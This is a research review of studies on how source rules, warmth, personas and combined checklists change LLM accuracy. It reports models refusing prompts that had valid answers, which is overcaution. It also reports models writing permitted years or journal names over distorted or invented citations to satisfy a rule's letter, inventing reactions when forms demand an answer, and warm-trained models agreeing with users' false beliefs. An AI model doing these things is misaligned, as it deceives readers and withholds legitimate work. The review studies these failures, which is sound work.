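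| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distortion | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabrication | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

Niimi's text also gives GPT-5.2's fabrication rate without reasoning as 8.8%, but the count of 20 records in 250 makes it 8.0%.

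With little or no reasoning, the models mostly ignored the rule and named real papers. One record correctly gave a paper's source as the proceedings of an AI conference. With reasoning, the models broke the rule far less often but altered or invented more records. For example, one model listed Autoformer, a NeurIPS paper, with its real title and authors but placed it in an IEEE journal with a made-up issue and page range. Of the 57 papers that the models invented with reasoning, 25 were surveys, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic.

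A distorted citation is harder to catch than a fabricated one, because a search for an invented title finds nothing. Searching for Autoformer finds a real paper by the right authors, so the reader also has to compare the journal's name to catch the error.

The last row of the table shows that with reasoning, GPT-5.2's violations fell by 62 percentage points, while distortion and fabrication together rose by 9. Most of the difference consists of real journal articles, some with minor errors. At least 133 of its 250 records with reasoning were both fully accurate and within the rule, compared with at most 31 without. So although the rule was strict, accurate records could often satisfy it, and reasoning helped GPT-5.2 find suitable articles. Niimi's conclusion that reasoning models replace honest violations with distortions is true of some records, but it doesn't describe this larger change.

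Gemini's results fit Niimi's conclusion better. With high reasoning, its fully accurate records fell from 158 to 123 and its fabrications rose from 15 to 30. The rise in distortion was statistically significant for both models, but the rise in fabrication was significant only for Gemini. These results are less certain than they look because the test treats all records as independent, while the model wrote them in lists of ten, and one bad list can contain several errors.

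The study also had no condition without the journal rule. The distorted records clearly suggest that the rule had an effect, since they present other publications as journal articles, but the invented records might have appeared without it. The study covered only two models and one field, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

### A rule about dates

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, made the comparison that Niimi did not. Four models wrote a paragraph with five references on each of 144 questions, first without a rule about dates and then with a permitted range of years. A program searched for every reference in two scholarly databases.

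| Model | References found, no date rule | References found, with date rule | References outside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38% | 12% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% | 2.6% |

The models obeyed the date rule almost perfectly, so a program that checked only the dates would have approved nearly every reference. Very few of those references could be confirmed. A model can satisfy the rule just by writing a permitted year, as it can satisfy Niimi's rule by writing a journal's name, but finding a real paper that fits is much harder.

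The share of references that the program classed as fabricated rose from 16% to 35% for Claude Sonnet and from 28% to 45% for GPT-4o. The program could not classify about half of all references, and a manual check of 35 of these found that 16 were fabricated. The rule limited references to recent years, typically the last five, for which the models' training data contained the fewest papers. Limiting them to the 1990s might produce fewer fabrications. Still, this is the clearest evidence that a rule about sources can lead a model to replace true statements with false ones, and it shows that the problem is not specific to reasoning models.

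### An honest way out

Niimi's prompt required ten records with every field filled in, including volume and page numbers, and forbade any explanation. A model that could recall only seven suitable articles couldn't report the shortfall without breaking these rules. It could give a low score in the field for its confidence that a paper existed, but Niimi's analysis of the errors doesn't use those scores.

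In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested how such forms affect 13 models. The models saw a social media post with thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in prose, in a form that offered "insufficient evidence" as an option, or in a form that required an opinion, several themes and a sample reaction. The table shows how often four commercial models invented a reaction.

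| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |

Whether GPT-5.5 invented a reaction depended on whether the form required an answer. When it did, adding an instruction not to infer people's feelings had no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form that required an answer in all 40 trials, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented reactions whatever the format. The other nine models, all with open weights and at most 26 billion parameters, invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials even when they could choose "insufficient evidence".

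The kind of field also affects whether the model makes up an answer. In a second test, the form asked about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer every time, because it had to pick from a list. In the quotation field, where it could enter any text, it always wrote that no quotation was available.

Models may also refuse to answer, and some do so far more often than others. When Vasileva banned a letter, about 90% of the failed answers from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro were refusals that explained why the task was impossible. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused in fewer than 1% of its failures and usually broke the rule instead. But both GPT models also refused many prompts that had a valid answer, so a refusal doesn't prove that no true answer fits the rule.

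Users can reduce the risk by stating what the model should do when it can't follow a rule, for example "If you know of no journal article for a claim, write 'no journal source found'." Niimi recommends such fallbacks but did not test them. Usman's results suggest that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would use one and that small open models often would not. A model with a search tool could also look for an article that fits the source rule. None of the models in the two citation studies could search.

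## Tone and persona instructions and factual accuracy

A friendly tone, unlike a banned word or a word count, depends on the wording of every sentence. Asking for one also suggests friendly behavior, such as softening bad news and avoiding contradiction, but this user wants the model to correct a date and reject an inference. An instruction about tone may therefore change the content of the model's answer as well as its wording.

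Qi and colleagues took the style rules in their tests from the models' own correct answers, so none of the rules required a tone that discouraged the right answer.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth makes models less accurate. They define warmth as how much a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. They argue that human writing often combines warm language with efforts to avoid disagreement, so a model that learns one may also learn the other.

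Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The original and warm versions of each model answered questions on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The average increase was 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The overall effect was 7.4 points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tests and models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests.

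The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

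Training can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches. To control for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the test condition, the error rates of these cold models rose by up to 3 percentage points or fell by up to 13. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tested the cold style on only two models.

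The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Four of the five did about as well as before on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and all five did about as well on arithmetic. They probably still had the knowledge they needed but used it less reliably in conversation.

### Warmth from a prompt alone

Typing "friendly" into a prompt does not retrain the model, so these figures don't apply directly. Ibrahim and colleagues also put their warmth instructions into the system prompts of versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o that had not been retrained. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently across models and tests. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, when the user stated a false belief.

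The instructions were also much stronger than a request for a friendly style. They told the model to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", to validate the user's feelings and to offer comfort with difficult information. They told the model to change only its style, but this did not prevent the losses.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Four ranged from no warmth to extreme warmth, and a fifth was the "closest friend" prompt. The other three limited warmth to suitable situations and told the model not to let it affect accuracy. One ended with "Warmth is a style choice, not a truth modifier." The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with GPT-4o mini before the slash and Llama after it.

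| System prompt | Arithmetic | Trivia | Common falsehoods | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no warmth | 91.5 / 39.0 | 73.2 / 66.4 | 82.0 / 74.3 | 75.6 / 55.0 |
| Friendly and polite | 89.6 / 43.6 | 74.0 / 69.2 | 82.7 / 74.4 | 76.2 / 56.0 |
| Warm and caring | 87.8 / 39.4 | 74.0 / 68.8 | 82.3 / 73.7 | 75.2 / 53.0 |
| Emotional connection above all | 86.1 / 39.0 | 72.0 / 70.2 | 81.1 / 67.7 | 74.4 / 51.6 |
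| Closest friend | 84.6 / 64.6 | 62.0 / 69.2 | 80.9 / 57.9 | 73.2 / 42.6 |
| Warm only on emotional topics | 90.4 / 35.6 | 74.6 / 69.6 | 83.3 / 79.5 | 76.2 / 61.8 |
| Accuracy first, then tone | 88.6 / 45.3 | 73.0 / 68.0 | 85.3 / 79.9 | 76.6 / 58.6 |
| Warm, with rules against false agreement | 90.1 / 33.3 | 73.6 / 67.0 | 85.3 / 79.9 | 76.6 / 61.4 |

The friendly prompt did almost no harm. It lowered GPT-4o mini's arithmetic score by 1.9 points, or about 25 of 1,319 problems, a drop that could be due to chance. Every other score in that row is slightly higher than it was without the warmth.

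Stronger warmth lowered some scores, despite the paper's title. With the "closest friend" prompt, Llama lost 16 points on common falsehoods and 12 on medicine, and its score on a separate test of medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%. GPT-4o mini's 11-point loss on trivia is harder to interpret, because the scoring program accepted only answers that matched the reference wording and could reject a chatty but correct answer.

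By contrast, Llama's arithmetic score rose from 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long prompt helped a weak model organize its reasoning. If so, the gain had little to do with warmth, and the prompt's length and detail may also have affected the other scores under that prompt.

The three prompts that protected accuracy gave both models their best results on common falsehoods. They did not reliably help with arithmetic, where one of them produced Llama's lowest score. Their largest effect was on a test of whether models will write disinformation on request, such as an article arguing that the moon landing was staged. GPT-4o mini was honest in 12% of cases with no warmth and 66% with the accuracy-first prompt, and Llama's rate rose from 50% to 85%. Extreme warmth also raised GPT-4o mini's rate, to 51%, so warmth does not always make a model more willing to say false things.

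### What the two studies show about each other

Shi and colleagues also trained two versions of each of three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, one with the original replies and the other with warm rewrites. Both versions generally did worse than the model before this training. On trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, the warm versions scored between 4 points lower and 9 points higher than those trained on the original replies. So someone who only compares a model before and after warmth training could attribute lower scores to warmth when training on the original replies would have lowered them too.

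This weakens the original before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't explain why the cold models kept their accuracy. Neither study trained the same model on warm, cold and unaltered replies. The studies also used different amounts of data, and the only model they shared, Llama 8B, was not in the cold control. An experiment with all three kinds of reply would settle much of the disagreement.

The difference between the two studies' tests matters for editing. Ibrahim and colleagues let models answer freely and had GPT-4o grade the answers, while Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about common falsehoods and medicine. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models lost little accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, so Shi and colleagues could have missed an effect that appears in free text.

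Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with questions about philosophy, politics and language research, where the user's view is an opinion, not a factual error. GPT-4o mini chose the user's view at least 89% of the time with every prompt, including the one without warmth, so warmth could hardly raise the rate further. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a friendly model would accept 1904 as the canal's opening year.

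The results support the finding that a user's feelings can affect accuracy. Adding an emotional sentence to medical reasoning questions lowered untrained Llama's score from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering.

### Accuracy first under sustained pressure

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in longer conversations. Over five messages, another model played a user who repeated requests, appealed to personal experience or pushed back. A third model gave separate grades for sycophancy and for how well the tested model acknowledged the user's feelings.

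Under this pressure, the models tended to give in to the user. When told to put accuracy first, they tended to over-correct and become cold or dismissive. An instruction meant to protect accuracy can make a model less friendly than the user wanted. Pulipaka and colleagues generated two candidates for each scenario and preferred the one that another model had failed, so the results don't show how often these failures occur in ordinary use.

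### What a persona adds and what it breaks

A persona instruction, such as "answer as a cardiologist", asks for a tone and suggests what a person in that role would include. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users assigned the model a role. They wrote each request in two versions, with and without the role, and added the same one to three rules to both. Eight models then answered and continued the conversation with a simulated user.

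The table shows five of the models. A program measured joint compliance with the rules. A language model gave each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for expert depth, such as attention to trade-offs and unusual cases, and one for how well the answer followed a complete and usable procedure.

| Model | Joint compliance without persona | With persona | Change in depth | Change in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
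| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 58% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 58% | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 60% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 59% | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85% | 56% | +0.96 | +0.80 |

Joint compliance fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. Most models gave deeper answers with more complete procedures, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved in neither respect. In one example, a request for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries produced a generic outline. When "as a data scientist" was added, the answer included a method for handling rare cases and a warning that large amounts of fluid can endanger patients with brain injuries.

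The losses were largest for rules that the model has to follow throughout the text, such as required and forbidden words, the number of times a word appears and the length of the answer. Fixed closing phrases were also affected, while titles and section labels were less affected. Ji and colleagues don't report separate figures for each type of rule. They suggest that the content a role encourages competes with the rules. Adjusting for the length of the answer barely changed the overall loss.

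In one of their cases, a user asked for a search pattern that finds mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, and banned commas from the response. Without a persona, the model gave only the pattern. With an "analyst" persona, it kept commas out of the pattern but used four in the explanation around it. Mittal's models also applied a formatting rule to only part of a reply.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that personas clearly changed instruction-following scores on IFEval at every model size tested. Their effect on reasoning scores, however, peaked in models with 7 billion parameters and was close to noise at 14 billion.

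### Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

Users often assign an expert role to get more reliable facts, but there is little evidence that this works. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested personas on six open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. When asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when told to be a maths expert.

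The same personas improved ratings for writing, role-play and extracting information from text, where format and tone matter more. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, though they did not test this mechanism. The higher ratings can be consistent with the fall in compliance that Ji and colleagues found, because a judge can prefer an email for its professional format even when it breaks a rule about exact length.

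*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| Generic expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Detailed role, chosen by text similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 |
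| Detailed role, chosen with a model's help | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

With the roles, answers looked more expert and were harder to read, but they were no more accurate. The judge did not look anything up, so it could have missed errors in confident technical prose.

A persona can create more opportunities for such errors. Ji and colleagues examined 321 answers in which Qwen3.5-397B, given a persona, included specific details without support. About a third of these failures involved statistics and a quarter involved named people or institutions. Across the Qwen models, personas no longer increased unsupported details after the researchers adjusted for answer length, which suggests that personas add such details mainly by making answers longer. The researchers did not check whether the details were false. Personas raised or lowered scores for factual correctness depending on which model did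 the grading, so the scores can't show whether personas make newer models more accurate.

### "Friendly" in the Panama Canal prompt

The closest test of "friendly" is the mildest warm prompt from Shi and colleagues, which asked for a polite, approachable tone and accurate answers. It had little effect on factual scores, so the word "friendly" alone probably won't make a model leave the wrong year in a draft. The evidence comes from two small models answering separate questions, and nobody appears to have tested the same request on a current model editing a draft.

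The draft itself may push the model toward agreement, because the user presumably believes what it says about 1904 and San Francisco. But the user has also asked for corrections, so a tendency to please the user could also lead the model to make them. The risk of wrongly agreeing is greater if the user adds "I'm fairly sure the dates are right" or mentions being upset about earlier criticism. Even then, the model may correct the year but soften its objection to the causal claim so much that the reply no longer identifies the inference as wrong.

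The user can reduce this risk by saying who the friendliness is for, for example "Use a friendly style for the reader, but correct every error plainly." This also makes the model less likely to use some of the 150 words to praise the draft. Adding "You are an experienced historian" is unlikely to make the dates more reliable. It might add useful depth to a longer text, but here it could make the model more likely to miss the word count or use a forbidden word.

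## Checking facts, style and logic in one request

The Panama prompt asks for corrected facts and repaired logic as well as a friendly tone, and some users also want the model to check the style. Most of the evidence on combined checks comes from simpler cases. Some researchers put unrelated problems in one prompt, and others asked a model for several judgments of the same text, in one request or several.

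### Unrelated problems in one prompt

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested whether models still solve a problem when the prompt also contains other problems. They took problems from one test set at a time and kept those that a model had solved in all three attempts when each problem was given alone. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these problems in one prompt, without changing their wording, and graded each answer separately.

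They measured accuracy on the single problems again in fresh runs, which gives them a baseline that SustainScore lacks. A problem that the model solved three times by luck lowers this baseline too.

Grouping questions still lowered accuracy on six of the eight test sets. The other two contained questions that need little reasoning. Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points on graduate-level science questions when it had to answer ten at once. Most responses used less than a quarter of the context window, so the models had not run out of space.

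The next table covers all the science questions, including those the models could not reliably solve alone. The last column shows how much less the models wrote per question, counting both reasoning and answer.

| Model | One question at a time | Six at a time | Change in tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | −18.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | −36.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | −67.4% |
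| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 66.7% | 56.4% | −67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 47.7% | 32.1% | −76.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | −80.5% |

Claude Opus 5 lost less than a point on this set. The groups were smaller, and the set includes questions that the model usually gets wrong even when asked them one at a time, so its score on those could only stay the same or improve.

### Is there a shared budget?

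Li and colleagues explain the losses by an "implicit thinking budget". They labelled each problem with a tag and used the tags to find how much of the reasoning concerned it. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens that a problem receives in a group of k, then approximately

T(k) / T(1) = k^m.

The median value of m across models and test sets was −0.54. At that value, each of ten problems gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone, and all ten together get about 2.9 times as much as a single problem. The total therefore grows, but more slowly than the number of problems, so "budget" is a loose name for it. If the total were fixed, m would be −1.

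Reasoning shrank by roughly the same proportion for long and short solutions, but accuracy fell most on problems that needed long reasoning. Li and colleagues infer that short solutions contain more reasoning than they need, while long ones contain little that can be removed safely. When they cut the models' reasoning off at fixed lengths, accuracy fell on the same kinds of problem, usually by more. This supports the idea that shorter reasoning causes at least some of the errors.

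The amount of reasoning doesn't determine the loss of accuracy by itself. Li and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 3 7B at three stages of its training. Grouping shortened its reasoning by similar amounts at all three, but the final version lost much less accuracy than the earlier ones. Problems with long solutions are also likely to be harder, so other disturbances might affect them more too.

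The experiment also lacks a condition like Emura and Sugawara's, in which the extra problems are present but the model is allowed to ignore them. Li and colleagues cite other work in which irrelevant text shortened a model's reasoning, so competition between tasks may not be necessary for the reduction. They say they don't know what causes it.

Problems that failed in one group tended to fail in others. For a given model, losses on individual problems at different group sizes correlated at 0.81 after correction for noise. Between models, the correlation was only 0.24, so knowing which problems are risky for one model helps little in predicting which are risky for another.

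Li and colleagues used this stability to save tokens. They put the robust problems in large groups and the fragile ones in small groups or alone. On average across models and seven of the test sets, this cut token use by 43% without lowering accuracy. On the science questions, it cut Claude Opus 5's token use by 24% and its accuracy by 0.4 points. When a simple program predicted which questions were fragile, Claude Opus 5 saved almost no tokens and its accuracy fell by two points.

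If the same thing happens when a model edits a draft, a combined request should harm the logic check more than the correction of a well-known date. Judging whether the canal caused San Francisco's growth takes more reasoning than recalling that it opened in 1914. This is an extrapolation, because every group contained independent problems of the same type, while an editor's checks all concern one text.

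### A small second task

Gupta and colleagues added tasks that were lighter than a full second problem. Their test set, CogLoadBench, keeps a reasoning problem fixed and changes what surrounds it. In one part, the model also had to remember a sequence of three words, count how often a keyword appeared or do some arithmetic. They scored only the answer to the main problem. The table shows average accuracy for five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 200 problems of each type.

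| Main problem | No second task | Remember words | Count a keyword | Do arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chains of linked facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies with a hidden rule | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Adding a second task lowered scores by 0 to 6.5 points. Scores on the analogies, which were the hardest for the models to begin with, fell with all three additions. Scores on the maths problems did not fall when the models also had to remember three words, but they did when the models had to count, perhaps because counting requires work throughout the text.

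For these models, a badly ordered prompt lowered accuracy far more than a small extra task did. When Gupta and colleagues mixed the steps of several maths problems together, accuracy on the target problem fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the prompt still contained all the information.

They also tried to detect load inside the model before it answers. Their Extraneous Load Score works as follows:

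1. Run the prompt through the model without generating an answer.
2. Compute 30 features of the model's internal activations, such as their strength, how concentrated they are, how much they change between layers and how closely the context matches the question.
3. Give these features to a small neural network, trained on pairs of prompts that contain the same problem with low and high extraneous load.
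4. Read off a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more inferred load.

The score separates difficulty from presentation fairly well. Harder maths problems lowered accuracy by 17 points and harder analogies lowered it by 57, but the score barely changed. The score also distinguished prompts with a second task from prompts without one, with a result of 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

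That last result is less impressive than it looks, because a second task is easy to see in the prompt. A simpler classifier that used the model's internal state at the end of the question scored 1.000. When the researchers left all prompts with second tasks out of the training data, their score was close to chance at detecting such prompts. The score may therefore reflect the internal states that particular kinds of prompt produce, rather than a general sign of strain.

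Gupta and colleagues then estimated the direction in which activations move as predicted load rises, and weakened activations along it while two Qwen3 models read long documents. Across 12 combinations of model, document type and load, the answers' overlap with the reference answer rose by an average of 0.42 points out of 100. Weakening a random direction instead lowered it by 0.03 points. Only one of the 12 changes was more than twice its standard error, and a user would be unlikely to notice the benefit.

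### Joint and separate calls

When a user asks for several checks of one draft, the checks share their material and may affect one another's verdicts. Let x be the text and c_1 to c_K the criteria, such as factual accuracy, sound logic and natural style. With separate calls, the model sees one criterion at a time and gives K verdicts in K requests:

v_i(separate) = M(x, {c_i}).

In a joint call, it sees the whole list and gives all K verdicts at once:

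v_i(joint) = the verdict on c_i in M(x, {c_1, …, c_K}).

Two different measures compare these methods. One is how often the verdict changes, P(v_i(joint) ≠ v_i(separate)). The other is the change in accuracy,

P(v_i(joint) = y_i) − P(v_i(separate) = y_i),

where y_i is the right verdict, usually taken from human judges. The first can be large while the second is zero. If 20 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts change, and ten of those changes correct a mistake while ten introduce one, the joint call is inconsistent with the separate calls but equally accurate.

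### How often verdicts change

Researchers from Peking University and Tencent measured the first quantity in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). In the paper, a "rubric" is one criterion on a checklist, and "rubric interference" means that the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the request. The table shows how often joint and separate calls gave the same verdict.

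| Model | Medical answers (met or not met) | Scientific answers (0 to 4) | General answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 77% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 72% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 71% | 61% |

The paper emphasizes more the share of answers for which every verdict matched, which was only 36% for Qwen3-32B on the medical answers. That share is low mostly because agreement rates multiply across criteria. With ten criteria and 89% agreement on each, all ten would match about 30% of the time if the matches were independent.

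Interference grew as the checklist got longer. On the scientific answers, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate ones by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both factual support and comprehension when it scored each separately. In a joint call, it gave 2 for factual support and 4 for comprehension.

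The researchers rule out random variation because the models gave the same verdict on repeated requests at least 98% of the time. But any edit to a prompt can change a borderline verdict, as rewording did with borderline maths problems in Qi and colleagues' tests. A reworded request with a single criterion would be a stricter control.

The changes also don't show that joint verdicts were worse. On the medical answers, the researchers compared both kinds of verdict with those of GPT-4.1. Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched GPT-4.1's 73% of the time in separate calls and 77% in joint calls, and the match rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 70% to 73%. For the two larger models, it fell by 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points in joint calls. GPT-4.1 is not a human expert, but this comparison gives no sign of a general loss in quality.

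The proposed remedy, SARA, trains a model to give the same verdicts whether it checks the criteria together or one at a time. The model first evaluates all the criteria in one response, and a program splits that response into one passage per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the model then processes each passage with only that criterion in its prompt. Training moves the original model's token probabilities in the joint call towards the copy's.

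On the scientific answers, this raised the share with fully matching verdicts from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. On the medical answers, it made no difference to Qwen3-32B. The paper says that SARA preserves the quality of the verdicts, but Qwen3-8B's joint agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77% to 73% after training. The method treats separate verdicts as correct, so it can also remove cases where the other criteria helped.

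### When joint calls did worse

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares models' judgments with people's. The test set has 425 prompts with images, each with two answers, and people decided which answer was better on each of several criteria. These include factuality, completeness and clarity for open-ended questions, and factuality, logic and conciseness for reasoning problems. Models judged the same pairs, first in a separate call for each criterion and then in one call for all of them. The table shows the average share of model choices that matched the human choices.

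| Model | Open-ended, separate | Open-ended, joint | Reasoning, separate | Reasoning, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 64.9% | 69.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 68.8% | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7% | 67.1% | 73.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 70.4% | 77.4% | 79.6% |

When one request checked facts, style and logic together, GPT-4o did worse on both the reasoning problems and the open-ended prompts, while GPT-5 did better on both. The other two models lost accuracy on the reasoning problems, and Gemini gained on the open-ended prompts.

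GPT-4o's loss was probably caused by a halo effect, in which a judgment of one quality influences judgments of others. Xiong and colleagues looked at cases where people chose different answers on two criteria, and measured how often a model did too. On the reasoning problems, GPT-4o did so in 84% of these cases when each criterion had a separate call, and in 59% when one call covered them all.

In one of their examples of this, a user asks for a man's age as a single decade. One answer says "30s" but invents details about period clothing. The other gives a range across two decades and invents nothing. When o4-mini judged completeness and factuality in separate calls, it preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factuality, as people did. When it judged both in one call, it counted the two-decade range against the second answer under both criteria and missed the invented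 clothing details.

Xiong and colleagues deliberately favoured pairs on which the criteria conflict, and 315 of the 425 prompts contain such a conflict. A halo effect does the most damage on pairs like these and none on pairs where one answer is better in every respect.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later found a similar weakness in small models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, they used Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B to judge medical and scientific answers against checklists. Judging all the criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so this comparison also measures agreement with other models, not with people.

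### When separate calls did worse

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on a larger set of human judgments. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, they chose the better answer or a tie. Twelve models then made the same choices, judging all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call, with or without writing a rationale before each verdict.

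The researchers used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives the three possible verdicts equal weight. Without rationales, separate calls scored only 0.2 points lower than joint ones on average. With rationales, separate calls scored 3.0 points lower, and they did worse for all 12 models.

The rationales raised the average by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 in separate calls. Much of the gain in joint calls came from three small models that had often failed to give a readable verdict, while six of the other nine models got worse. In separate calls, the loss was largest for truthfulness, at 4.6 points.

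Ties may explain part of this. Annotators judged 72% of the pairs equally truthful and 95% equally safe, but the models chose "tie" much less often. The models' rationales averaged 65 tokens in separate calls and 33 in joint calls. A model that has to write at length about truthfulness alone may find a trivial difference and base its verdict on it. In a joint call, it can mention that difference under another criterion and declare a tie on truthfulness. Mikhailov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

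The comparison favours joint calls in one respect. The researchers tried three wordings of the prompt in joint calls without rationales, chose the best one for each language and used it in every condition. A wording chosen for separate calls might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also ran each model only once per condition, and one annotator labelled each pair before a second person reviewed it. Still, a loss in all 12 models is hard to dismiss as noise. The loss is about as large as some of those from joint calls in *Multi-Crit*, and it is based on more judgments and models.

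The model's rationales were a poor guide to whether its verdicts were right. People reading the rationale for a wrong verdict could tell which answer the model preferred in 87% of cases, and the rationale supported the correct verdict in only 2%. A coherent explanation of why a draft has no factual errors is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

### A comparison with newer models

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the newest models in these comparisons: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models were given about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion, all with human verdicts. The texts included essays, chemistry answers, medical advice and dialogue. Each model first judged one criterion at a time, and later whole checklists.

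The main purpose was to compare these models with cheaper classifiers, and the choice of mode did not change any of the conclusions. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two modes, because a model's accuracy could shift by a few points without changing those conclusions. The whole-checklist runs were also done eight days after the others, so a change in a provider's system could have hidden or created a small difference between the modes.

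In this study, different judges often made the same mistakes. When one of the classifiers was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Splitting a request removes interference between criteria, but it can't correct a mistake the model would make anyway.

### What could decide which method is better

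Several differences between these studies could explain the mixed results, though nobody has varied them all in one experiment.

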